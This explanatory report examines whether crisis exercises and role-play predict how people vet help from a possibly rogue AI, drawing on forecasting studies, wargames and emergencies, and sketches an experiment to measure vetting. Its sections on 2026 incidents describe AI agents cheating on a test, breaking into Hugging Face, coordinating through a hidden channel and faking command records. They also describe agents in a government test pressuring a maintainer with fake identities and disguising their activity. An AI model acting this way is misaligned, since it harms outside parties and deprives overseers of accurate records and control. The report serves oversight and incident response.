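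### Objections to the forecasting studies

*Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) answered several objections that reviewers had raised to Green's first study. Armstrong wasn't a neutral judge, since he and his colleagues had collected the role-play results for four of the six conflicts. He had also expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so he told Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to their concerns. Armstrong said it would be useful for a believer in game theory to repeat the work.

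One objection is that researchers pick interesting conflicts, which may be interesting because their outcomes surprised the experts. That would make expert judgement look worse than it is. To test this, Armstrong compared the three conflicts that were easiest to predict with unaided judgement with the three that were hardest. Role-play reduced errors by about half in both groups. Green found similar results when he divided the eight conflicts by how hard the game theorists had found them to predict.

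Other critics suggested that game theory might work better on some types of conflict. Green chose his three new conflicts to match the types that game theorists had studied. The game theorists' accuracy rose from 26% on the earlier five conflicts to 39% on the new three, but the role-players' accuracy on the new three was 63%.

These checks support the finding about which method is better. They are weaker evidence of how far the result extends, because each conflict had a few parties and a short list of possible decisions. A team that receives an AI's list of infected servers has no short list to choose from. It could disconnect some servers, test others, call a contractor or do something the organisers never thought of, so its real choice would be harder to predict with an exercise.

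Another weakness is that most players were students with no experience of the roles. Armstrong pointed out that some may not have taken the exercise seriously, which should have made role-play less accurate. The game theorists had more reason to try, because Green planned to publish their names. The use of students therefore doesn't explain why role-play forecast the decisions better than the game theorists did, though experienced people might have done even better.

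It's also unclear how much game theory the game theorists used. Five students who had taken game theory courses read the experts' explanations of their predictions and rated how far the experts had applied it, from 0 to 10. The average was 2.2. The comparison is really between role-play and a busy expert's opinion, which is still useful to an official deciding whom to consult. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied to his commentators that none of their concerns threatened his preference for role-play.

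Designers of AI exercises rely on this research. Avin and colleagues cite a later study by Green, Graefe and Armstrong as evidence that role-play can forecast well. In that study, people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position predicted badly, while groups who acted out the conflict did much better. This suggests that interaction between players makes the forecasts accurate.

If so, role-play may be less useful for predicting vetting, which can involve very little interaction. An analyst deciding whether to open a log, for example, is not bargaining with anyone. Green's first study included one conflict with no opponent present, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a harmful product. Role-players predicted the decision correctly 76% of the time, and game theorists 84%. This is only one case, but it does not suggest that role-play has a special advantage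 when the other side is absent.

The studies also scored what each group decided, not how it reached that decision. Two teams could both disconnect the right servers, one after a careful check and the other without checking, so a role-play could correctly predict the disconnection and still be wrong about whether people would check first.

### When the rehearsed disaster happened

An exercise can reveal gaps in planning even if the players don't behave realistically. For example, it can show that a city has too few buses to evacuate its residents even if the person playing the mayor is quite unlike the real one. Several exercises came before disasters that resembled them, and comparing each exercise with the later disaster shows which kinds of findings proved accurate.

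In July 2004, emergency officials in Louisiana held an exercise called Hurricane Pam, in which a fictional storm flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. The planners had foreseen that many residents would be unable to leave and that the city would need a huge rescue and shelter operation. They had assumed that water would spill over the levees, and did not foresee that floodwalls would give way. They also expected tens of thousands of deaths, while Katrina killed fewer than two thousand people. Much of the follow-up work was unfinished when Katrina arrived, including plans to transport people without cars. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the response concluded in 2006 that officials had only partly carried out the lessons of the exercise.

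Crimson Contagion was a 2019 US government exercise about an influenza pandemic that began in China. Players ran into shortages of protective equipment and ventilators, confusion over which federal agency was in charge, and disagreement between states about closing schools. All of these problems recurred with COVID-19 in 2020. But laboratories already knew how to test for influenza, so the exercise gave little warning of the trouble the United States would have in testing for a new disease. Some of its lessons went unheeded, but the main part of the exercise took place in August, only months before the first American cases, which left little time to rebuild a stockpile or a supply chain.

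The British government had more time to act on its exercise, Cygnus, which also simulated an influenza pandemic, in October 2016. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It identified social care as a particular weakness, and care homes suffered badly in 2020. The exercise began when the pandemic was already well under way, so the players didn't work through how to stop the disease from spreading or whether to order a lockdown. The government had not completed all of the recommended work when COVID-19 arrived more than three years later.

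In the 1960s, the US military ran the SIGMA games to rehearse the war in Vietnam. According to War on the Rocks, their findings were remarkably consistent even though the players, design and situation changed. In the 1962 game, the team playing the communist side said it meant to win even if that took years, while the American side seemed to want only to avoid losing. The game's lesson was that American troops, once sent, would "be there for some time".

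That forecast was good about the kind of war it would be but vague about its length. "Some time" could have meant two years, and American troops stayed until 1973. Senior officials took part in later SIGMA games, so the warning reached people close to the decision, and the United States still went to war. Those officials didn't necessarily ignore the games, since someone could have believed the warning and still preferred a long war to abandoning South Vietnam.

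In all of these cases, the exercise was most reliable about weaknesses that already existed, such as too few ventilators or a strategy that couldn't outlast the enemy's. It was less reliable about details that the organisers had to invent, such as how the levees would fail or which virus would spread. The gaps that players found in rogue-AI exercises therefore deserve to be taken seriously, because they would exist in a real crisis whether or not officials behaved as the players did. The players in Robot Insurgency had no list of infrastructure to disconnect, and the European officials had no independent way to assess an AI model.

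### The exercises people forget

These pairs make exercises look better at predicting events than they are, because people went looking for the exercises after the disaster. Suppose an agency runs fifty exercises, each about a different catastrophe, and none happens exactly as written. If an earthquake strikes, journalists will find the earthquake exercise and report that officials had a warning, but they won't mention the other forty-nine.

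Judging how well exercises predict disasters would also require counting the exercises that no similar disaster followed and the disasters that no exercise had covered. Even a close match may mean little if the exercise's finding was common. Confusion over who is in charge, for example, occurs in so many exercises and emergencies that this finding would probably have matched any emergency that came next.

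Green's first paper opens with a story that has the same problem. Managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors before a new market opened. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the company ignored the result, but a manager later said the role-play had "already foretold the future". A company whose role-play turned out to be wrong would have had less reason to mention it. Green's experiments avoid this problem because he reported every conflict he tested, including the artists' dispute, in which most role-players were wrong.

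Historians can reduce the bias by examining old games whether or not their predictions came true. In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) re-examined a sample of declassified professional games and found that many had major errors. He still considers such games invaluable, and implies that current ones will have similar flaws. Flawed games could still be valuable for training and planning, but the errors are a reason not to treat a game's outcome as a forecast.

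Selective memory will affect AI exercises too. RAND alone has run hundreds of simulations in its "Day After AGI" series, so a future incident will probably resemble at least one of them. A match would be impressive only if RAND's researchers had said beforehand which scenario or behaviour they considered likely.

### Do exercises improve later performance?

An exercise could fail to predict how people behave because it taught them to behave differently. For example, players might accept an AI's list unchecked, learn that it was harmful, and therefore check the next one in a real incident.

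The evidence for such improvement is thin. Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health-emergency exercises in 2017 and found that participants often reported gains in knowledge and confidence. Researchers usually collected these reports soon after the exercise. Few studies followed participants into a real emergency, which is hard to do because emergencies are rare and unpredictable.

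Skryabina and other researchers later studied health staff who had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing in 2017. Staff who had taken part in exercises tended to feel better prepared. This evidence is closer to real conduct, but it still relies on self-reports. Staff who volunteer for exercises may also already be more capable or more interested in emergencies.

Confidence is an especially poor measure of how well responders vet an AI's help. A responder who has attended a workshop on rogue AI may feel able to spot a deceptive answer and so check less. Asking trained staff what they checked isn't much better, because the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues remembered their own checks unreliably. A better measure would be whether trained staff opened the logs more often than untrained staff in a real incident, but the AI incidents of 2026 are too recent and too few for that comparison.

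### The dispute over crisis games

Researchers at RAND were arguing over these problems in 1964, when Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated a series of drafts about crisis games through RAND's internal mail. In these games, players act as governments in a confrontation. Schelling and Jones defended them. Levine thought the arguments were still relevant when he republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

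Levine doubted that the games were a sound research tool. He argued that the way organisers set up a game introduces biases, so even the hypotheses it produces may not be worth pursuing. He also warned that readers may well mistake a game's results for confirmed policy conclusions if the write-up words them that way.

The rogue-AI exercises carry that risk. Some players in each of the four runs of Robot Insurgency said that defending against AI attacks would probably require AI defences. A briefing could shorten this to "exercises show that we need AI defences", although no player had tested one. This would present an opinion as a finding, and an official who read it would have no reason to ask how to check such a defence before relying on it.

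Schelling had already argued for the games in 1961, in a passage that Green quotes. He wrote that no straightforward analysis can map all the routes a crisis might take, but that people playing against each other do produce that complexity. Someone playing the opponent has every reason to look for the opponent's best move, which a planner working alone may never think of.

Levine and Schelling could both be right, because a game can reveal a possibility without showing how likely it is. For example, the Berkeley game in which a president gave an AI control of the military shows how informed people could end up trusting an AI whose loyalty they doubted. We can't infer from it whether one president in ten would do the same or nine in ten.

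In the same year as the original exchange, Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, used three RAND games to compare decisions in games with decisions in real crises, and to consider whether violence escalated differently in the two. Levine knew these games at first hand, since he is among the participants thanked in RAND's full report. Averch and Lavin presented their comparisons as observations and judgements, as three games could hardly support stronger claims.

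Four decades later, Rubel (2006) said in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that there were still no accepted criteria for deciding whether a game was fatally flawed, and that verdicts on prominent games too often depended on organisational politics. If that is still true, a laboratory that wanted to show its staff could handle a rogue AI could call its own exercise a success, and outsiders would have no agreed standard for disputing it.

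### The modern case for learning from wargames

Real evidence about rogue-AI crises is hard to obtain, as it is for other rare events. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations research* that wargames can help researchers study such events.

Their case rests on ecological validity, or how closely behaviour in a test matches behaviour in the real world. They give four reasons why wargames should have more of it than other methods such as surveys: games immerse players in the situation, experienced players resemble the real decision-makers, players interact as officials do, and players face the consequences of their own choices.

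A basic tabletop lacks the last of these advantages because its scenario stays the same whatever players decide. Robot Insurgency also partly lacked the second, because most of its players were analysts. The argument is therefore weakest for rogue-AI exercises that consist of a discussion in which people only say they would check an AI's advice.

In *Article Review 157*, Rachel Tecott (2022) of the US Naval War College praises the article but questions how widely its argument applies. She points out that a game could be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough. If the real crisis involves the destruction of cities and millions of deaths, she writes, it's a leap to conclude that players would think and act as officials would under that stress. She also notes that a finding from one scenario may not apply to another, and that adjudicators may push the game in the direction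 they want.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues recommend using games to explain why something happened rather than to predict what will happen. Tecott finds this too modest. She argues that if a game shows what causes people to behave in a certain way, it should also improve predictions of how they will behave when that cause is present. She means probabilistic predictions, and agrees that nobody should forecast a whole crisis from a single game.

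Her argument is persuasive for comparisons within a game. If organisers ran many games, gave only half of the teams a deadline, and found that those teams consistently checked less, that would be some evidence that deadlines reduce checking outside games too. The rate of checking would be harder to predict from a game. Teams that checked 80% of offers in a game might check 40% in a crisis, even if a deadline lowered the rate in both.

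### Do experts and students play differently?

Experts might be expected to behave more like the officials they represent than students do. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor, who study how political elites make decisions, observe that nearly all experiments on how people handle complexity and risk have used university students. The people who make important political decisions usually have far more experience.

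In Green's exercise on a nurses' dispute, two of the 22 groups consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. They played for an hour and a half without reaching an agreement, while the other groups typically took between 45 minutes and an hour. When Green stopped the two experienced groups and asked what would have happened, both chose the real outcome, as most of the other groups did. A study that recorded only outcomes would miss the difference in time, which matters here because vetting is part of the process. Two groups are far too few, though, to show that experts generally take longer.

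Experience helps much less when people try to predict a conflict without acting it out. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert forecasts with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing. The experts were also right less often when they were confident. Their high-confidence forecasts were right 28% of the time and their low-confidence ones 41%, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. Watching engineers is therefore a better way to learn whether they would check an AI's code than asking an expert, even a confident one.

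In the aircraft task, West Point cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public did. This is the best evidence that the choice of players matters when studying vetting. Organisers who used ordinary volunteers to represent soldiers would have overestimated how easily the AI could mislead soldiers. The cadets were students, though, so "student" and "expert" are crude categories. Training in the particular task may matter more than rank or age.

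The role that organisers assign a player can also change how the player reads the evidence. Green describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which people read identical material about a legal dispute after learning which side they would represent. Each group interpreted the material in its own side's favour. A player assigned to a company's safety team might find an AI's answer more suspicious than a player assigned to restore the power supply would, even if both would react alike in their own jobs.

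### What a game leaves out

A real crisis differs from a game in several ways that could affect vetting. Hardly anyone has compared the two directly, so the effects of these differences are mostly inferred.

Frightened responders might seize on an AI's ready-made list as the quickest way out, or they might become suspicious of every AI and refuse sound help. In Robinette and colleagues' maze experiments, people told to imagine an emergency gave up on a bad robot faster than people playing for a bonus, but nobody was in danger.

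Fatigue probably reduces checking. Robot Insurgency lasted two hours, whereas responders to a real attack might work through several nights. A tired analyst may skim a log she would have read closely on the first day, or assume a colleague has already tested the code. A team will probably vet more carefully in a short morning exercise than at the end of a long incident.

Responders who could be held liable have a reason to check an AI's advice, because they may later have to justify their actions to a regulator or a court. This would fit the link that Mosier and colleagues found between pilots' sense of accountability and their double-checking. But a responder worried about blame might also follow an approved AI tool so they can later say "the system recommended it". The company's lawyers may also be worried enough to forbid any use of AI during the incident, and the team will then reject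 good help without vetting it.

In a real crisis, a team might check an AI's advice either more or less than it did in the exercise, because mistakes and delays could both cause real losses. Disconnecting the wrong servers could cut power to a hospital, which is a reason to check first. But the attack could reach the hospital while the team is checking.

Players also know from the start that the crisis involves a rogue AI. Real responders may spend the first hours or days believing they are dealing with criminals or a software fault. During that time, they would have no special reason to doubt the AI assistant they use every day, so they would probably check its advice much less than players do.

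## How did responders behave in real emergencies?

Players in an exercise know that the crisis is invented, but on 9 November 1979 American officers had good reason to think an invented attack was real. Software meant for testing computers had sent a simulated Soviet missile strike to the live warning screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. AI played no part, but a machine gave urgent, false information to people who had only minutes to act on it.

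### The NORAD false alarm

*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, later director of the CIA. William Odom, a military assistant, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and told him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski said he would wait for a second call confirming the launch and the targets before he called the president. In the second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems weren't reporting any launches.

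The useful check compared the screens with sensors that had played no part in producing the warning. Screens at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed the same attack because they were all repeating information from NORAD. Their agreement therefore did not confirm the attack, although it made a local glitch seem unlikely, as Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

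Checking whether the attack was real took six to eight minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data appeared until NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives six minutes until satellite data failed to confirm the attack. Either delay would have used up most or all of the president's decision time. The check was possible only because the satellites and radars were already running and staff knew to consult them.

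Officers also took precautions while they checked. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. These steps were easy to reverse, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident and complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

NORAD officers later told a senator that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. If so, it is odd that Brzezinski's second call described a bigger attack. The officers' doubts may have taken several minutes to reach the White House, or they may have remembered being more sceptical than they were, as the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues misremembered their checks.

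Another false alarm followed on 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made NORAD's messages show 2 and then 200 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but this time NORAD launched no fighters, and commanders stood down once the sensors showed nothing unusual. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that officials might have reacted more dangerously if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political dispute.

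A rogue AI would also be harder to catch than a faulty chip, which couldn't alter the satellite data to match its false message. An AI with access to several systems might falsify both the warning and the evidence responders would use to check it.

### The response to the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an experimental internal model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym.

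The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report. The date of the lockout comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Date in 2026 | What responders did |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym run and advise that it needn't stop. |
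| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI staff find that agents have taken over an internal software repository. They rebuild it, and testing resumes. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises a new alert at 12:03 UTC. Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
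| 20 July | The companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 23–29 July | Staff report the internal model family shut down on 23 July, then find and shut down another version on 29 July. |

The first alert is the most instructive. OpenAI's staff investigated it and correctly found that agents in a test were using the repository as a message board. They had the main facts two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but they misjudged how serious these were, and the finding didn't change what the company did. When the repository failed on 4 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate what the agents' communication meant.

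According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. An earlier alert would have helped only if the team had stopped the test, which the staff who answered the June alert didn't do. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if staff didn't answer an alert promptly.

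On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took more than five and a half hours to stop the tests after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's own systems. Pausing the tests while staff investigated would probably have done much less harm than the delay. But staff didn't yet know that the alert concerned a test, so they may not have known what to pause.

No AI identified the attacker. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already replaced two because the intruder had used them. This is how OpenAI discovered its own role, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Each company held part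 of the evidence, and they confirmed the attacker's identity within a day by comparing records.

Hugging Face acted without waiting for that answer. By 16 July it had closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials. These steps made sense whoever was responsible, and players in Robot Insurgency looked for steps of the same kind.

The shutdown also shows why responders should check a list for omissions. A report on 23 July that every workload using the model family had stopped would have looked complete, but six days later staff found a version it would have missed.

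### How responders used AI, and how they checked it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorting the company's security alerts helped to flag an intrusion. Staff then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face staff had wanted to use leading commercial models, but those models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack code. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Fortune (2026) reported that this choice attracted even more attention than the attack itself.

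Running the model in-house kept stolen credentials and attack data from leaving the company and prevented outsiders from altering the model's answers in transit. But Hugging Face didn't yet know which model the attacker had used, and said it might have been an open-weight one, so its staff couldn't have ruled out that they were analysing the attack with the same model that had carried it out. The disclosure doesn't mention any test of GLM-5.2 before the staff relied on it, although it advises other companies to have a model "vetted and ready before an incident".

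*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which says that investigators checked the reconstructed actions against logs from Hugging Face's own platform. They also used GLM-5.2 to decode most of the attackers' encrypted commands. Decoding is fairly easy to verify if someone runs the decoding step instead of accepting the model's version of the text. The model's judgement about which actions did real damage and which were decoys is harder to verify, because people may never look again at an action it has dismissed.

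Better detection wouldn't have helped if nobody had been available to respond. About two-thirds of the recorded actions took place on the weekend of 11–12 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that this hadn't always happened before.

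Wijk and colleagues had a harder problem, because they knew that the model helping them had taken part in the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August, with about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and those agents produced well over a thousand pages. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack.

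The investigators inspected selected passages by hand, traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts, and compared their reconstructed times with 20 exact times from OpenAI. But they say they still had to defer to the AI "to a substantial extent", and it made errors that they didn't catch for some time. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

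The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it said that the first might have overstated the problem. Both agents ran on the same model, so the second review repeated the first one's bias.

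Wijk and colleagues didn't notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had. They used it anyway because people couldn't have read so much material in the time available. A model from another developer would have been a more independent check, though OpenAI would have had to let outsiders send that model confidential transcripts.

The transcripts and messages weren't fully reliable either. In over 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command it ran. The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The message records were copied only after agents had gained control of the system that held them, so the investigators couldn't rule out that agents had altered them.

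This is the best-documented case of people vetting help from a suspect system. The investigators recognised the danger, checked the help in several ways and said where those checks fell short. But the attack was over, and a mistake would have led to a wrong report instead of another intrusion. The investigators also specialise in deceptive AI, and an ordinary security team might not have thought to ask whether the model was lying.

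### A maintainer refuses an agent's code

Less than a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, agents in a British government test also acted against outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the case in its *Incident Report*. During the test, which ran from 25 to 28 July, the agents had internet access and some safety filters were switched off. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's finding that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. Cyber Daily reports that these actions came from ten of the attempts.

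In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agent researched the project's maintainers, created fake online identities and tried to pressure one maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer rejected it.

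The refusal is a recorded case of a person turning down harmful help from an AI, but it doesn't show why the maintainer refused. The maintainer may have read the code and found the fault, distrusted the unfamiliar accounts, or disliked being pressured. Responders would draw a different lesson from each explanation. A maintainer who distrusts strangers might also reject sound code from them and accept malicious code from a familiar assistant.

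Open-source projects commonly require a maintainer to approve a change before it goes in, so doing nothing keeps the code out. Many responders lack that advantage. At the electricity company in the earlier example, doing nothing would have let the rogue agents reach the grid. The maintainer also may not have known that an AI was involved, in which case the refusal reflects ordinary caution towards strangers rather than a judgement about AI.

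The fake identities show that several people who seem to agree with an AI's proposal may all be the AI itself. Responders who want a second opinion need to choose whom they ask and reach them through a channel the AI doesn't control. They should also keep their own copy of whatever the AI sends, because this agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it.

One refusal can't show how often people would refuse, and Out-Law News quotes AISI describing this kind of pressure on a maintainer only in the most serious case. AISI did examine all 122 attempts, though, and says the unsanctioned ones were unsuccessful, so it isn't reporting only a case that turned out well.

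AISI's own staff discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the test began, when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. They began investigating within an hour. AISI published its account a week later.

### How the exercises compare with 2026

The events of 2026 matched several of the difficulties that players had met in exercises, but left the main question about vetting largely untested.

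| What the exercises suggested | What happened in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responders struggle to identify who is responsible. | Hugging Face learned whose agents they were a week after locking them out. | Matched |
| Nobody has agreed when an AI incident becomes an emergency. | OpenAI's staff understood the June activity but let the test continue. | Matched |
| Outsiders depend on the developer's account. | Wijk and colleagues used records that OpenAI supplied. Hugging Face had its own logs. | Partly matched |
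| Responders want AI defenders. | Hugging Face and the outside investigators relied on AI. | Matched |
| People plan to use AI defenders without discussing how to check them. | Wijk and colleagues checked their AI's work and described the errors. | Contradicted |
| A leader under pressure accepts an offer from an AI of unknown loyalty. | No leader is known to have faced such an offer. | Untested |

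Attribution was a smaller problem at Hugging Face than in Robot Insurgency, where players feared blaming China for an attack by a rogue AI. Not knowing the culprit was inconvenient for Hugging Face, but it didn't stop the company from removing the intruder, and nobody was considering military retaliation. The delay in identifying the culprit would have mattered more if the agents had still been attacking other companies.

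The outside investigators depended on the developer even more than the European exercises had suggested. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and dates, chose how to search for transcripts, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The analysis tool's safety filters initially obstructed the investigators, and only OpenAI could switch them off. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI was forthcoming and gave them more data when they asked. However, they didn't examine how OpenAI had detected or contained the agents, so much of the timeline above still relies on the company's own account. In late July, shortly before this work began, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

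RAND's players expected to want AI defenders, but in July the best-known ones wouldn't do the work. A team that suddenly loses its preferred AI may use whatever is available, with little time to test it. Hugging Face had the expertise and machines to run a large model itself, but a hospital or water company might have neither.

The contradiction in the table may come from differences in the task and the people. RAND's players had two hours to discuss a future programme, while Wijk and colleagues were writing a research report in which they had to explain their methods. The contradiction doesn't establish that responders in general check AI more carefully in reality than in exercises.

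These events were all much smaller than the scenarios. Robot Insurgency involved deaths and attacks on infrastructure across the United States. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. AISI knew of no real-world harm from its test. Hugging Face's staff could contact OpenAI, hire forensic specialists and run GLM-5.2 on machines they controlled. In an attack on the scale of RAND's scenario, responders might not be able to rely on the phone network, the specialists' own systems or the power supply to those machines.

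## What would an exercise need in order to measure vetting?

Nobody has published an exercise built to measure vetting. Organisers could create one by running a wargame as an experiment. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a game of this kind. It takes the term "experimental wargame" from *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues), meaning a wargame that uses experimental methods to test a hypothesis. Andrew Reddie, who worked on both papers, told AFCEA, an association for people in military communications, that researchers can't answer some important questions about international security from observation because there is nothing to observe. There is nearly as little to observe about vetting in a rogue-AI crisis, since the incidents of 2026 barely tested it.

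In SIGNAL, three players run fictional countries, two of which have nuclear weapons. To test whether more specialised weapons, such as precise low-yield ones, made nuclear use more likely, the researchers randomly gave some groups only traditional nuclear weapons and others both types. Everything else stayed the same, so a consistent difference in nuclear use would suggest that the weapons caused it. A study of vetting could vary the deadline in the same way.

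### One crisis in eight versions

Suppose every team faces the crisis at the electricity company and receives the AI's list of 40 servers. The list is accurate in half of the runs, and in the other half it contains healthy servers that monitor the grid and omits the infected ones. The organisers also randomly assign the deadline, say 20 or 60 minutes, and the stated source of the list, which is either the suspect system or an AI from another developer on a separate network. Combining these options gives eight versions of the exercise.

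The organisers should randomise the source separately from the accuracy of the list. If every harmful list came from the suspect system, the organisers couldn't tell whether teams had reacted to the source or to something odd in the list. The two lists should also match in length, format and tone. In the Snow Globe game, Brennan and colleagues noticed that long answers seemed to put players off, so a wordier list might go unread for reasons unrelated to trust.

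SIGNAL has no clock inside its story, because its designers didn't want to favour weapons that act quickly. A vetting study needs one, and each check has to take real minutes. Even the short deadline should allow time for at least one useful check, since a team with no time to check anything hasn't chosen whether to check.

Players also need practice. Letchford and colleagues added tutorials and a trial round without consequences, and found that fewer players then made poor first-round choices that affected the rest of the game. In a vetting study, a player who doesn't know how to open a server's log would look the same as one who chose not to open it.

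The rules mustn't reward checking either. SIGNAL's designers attached no special penalty to nuclear weapons, because a penalty would have discouraged the behaviour they wanted to study. Points for caution would encourage vetting, and so would a facilitator who asked whether anyone wanted to verify the list.

### Recording and scoring the checks

An objective written on FEMA's model might be that, within the deadline and before disconnecting any server, the team compares at least one entry on the list with evidence the AI didn't supply. This objective belongs in the evaluators' guide, because including it in the players' briefing would prompt the team to make the comparison.

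For each check, observers would log who made it, what it was, when it began and ended, and whether the evidence was independent of the AI. They would also log requests for the AI to explain itself, but those wouldn't meet the objective.

Records kept by hand will miss things. Players of SIGNAL's board version filled in data sheets, and important conversations could go unrecorded. The online version logged every action and message, including tokens that players placed on the map and then took back. A similar log of a vetting exercise would show when somebody starts a check and abandons it as time runs out, which is probably the most direct sign that the deadline affected vetting. Computer logs won't capture a question shouted across the room, so the organisers should also record audio. Whoever classifies the recordings shouldn't know whether the list was harmful.

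The final decision and the log give three scores:

- the share of harmful help that teams used;
- the share of sound help that they rejected;
- the time they spent checking.

The organisers have to decide how to classify ambiguous cases before the first run. For example, they might count a list as used if the team disconnects any of the monitoring servers on it, and record a team that runs out of time separately from one that refuses.

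An exercise needs all three scores because a team can get a perfect score on one by ignoring another. The table compares three invented policies. It assumes a loss of 1,000 for using harmful help, 500 for rejecting sound help and 10 for each hour of delay.

| Policy | Harmful help used | Sound help rejected | Time checking | Average loss if half of offers are harmful | Average loss if a tenth are harmful |
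|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | None | 500 | 100 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 100% | None | 250 | 450 |
| Check first | 20% | 10% | 12 minutes | 127 | 67 |

Refusing every offer leads to smaller losses than accepting every offer when half of the offers are harmful, but to much larger losses when a tenth are. A study would probably make half of its offers harmful, because that measures both kinds of error efficiently, but its organisers shouldn't conclude from this that refusing is the safer policy. They can recalculate the losses for whatever rate of harmful offers they think is realistic. The result will still be approximate, because people who see fewer harmful offers may also check less.

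### How many runs would it take?

The simplest comparison is whether teams with the short deadline are less likely to make an independent check. Suppose 70% of teams check when they have plenty of time and 50% do when they don't. The standard formula for the number of decisions needed in each group is:

**n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²**

Here *a* and *b* are the two rates, 0.7 and 0.5, and *m* is their average, 0.6. The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, which means that if deadlines made no difference, the researchers would wrongly report a difference in 5% of studies. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The top of the fraction is about 3.72 and the bottom is 0.04, so each group needs 93 decisions. If each team makes one decision, the two groups need 186 runs.

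The 70% and 50% are guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Fall in checking | Runs per group | Total runs | Players, in teams of 3 | Players, in teams of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 40% | 42 | 84 | 252 | 1,008 |
| 70% to 50% | 93 | 186 | 558 | 2,232 |
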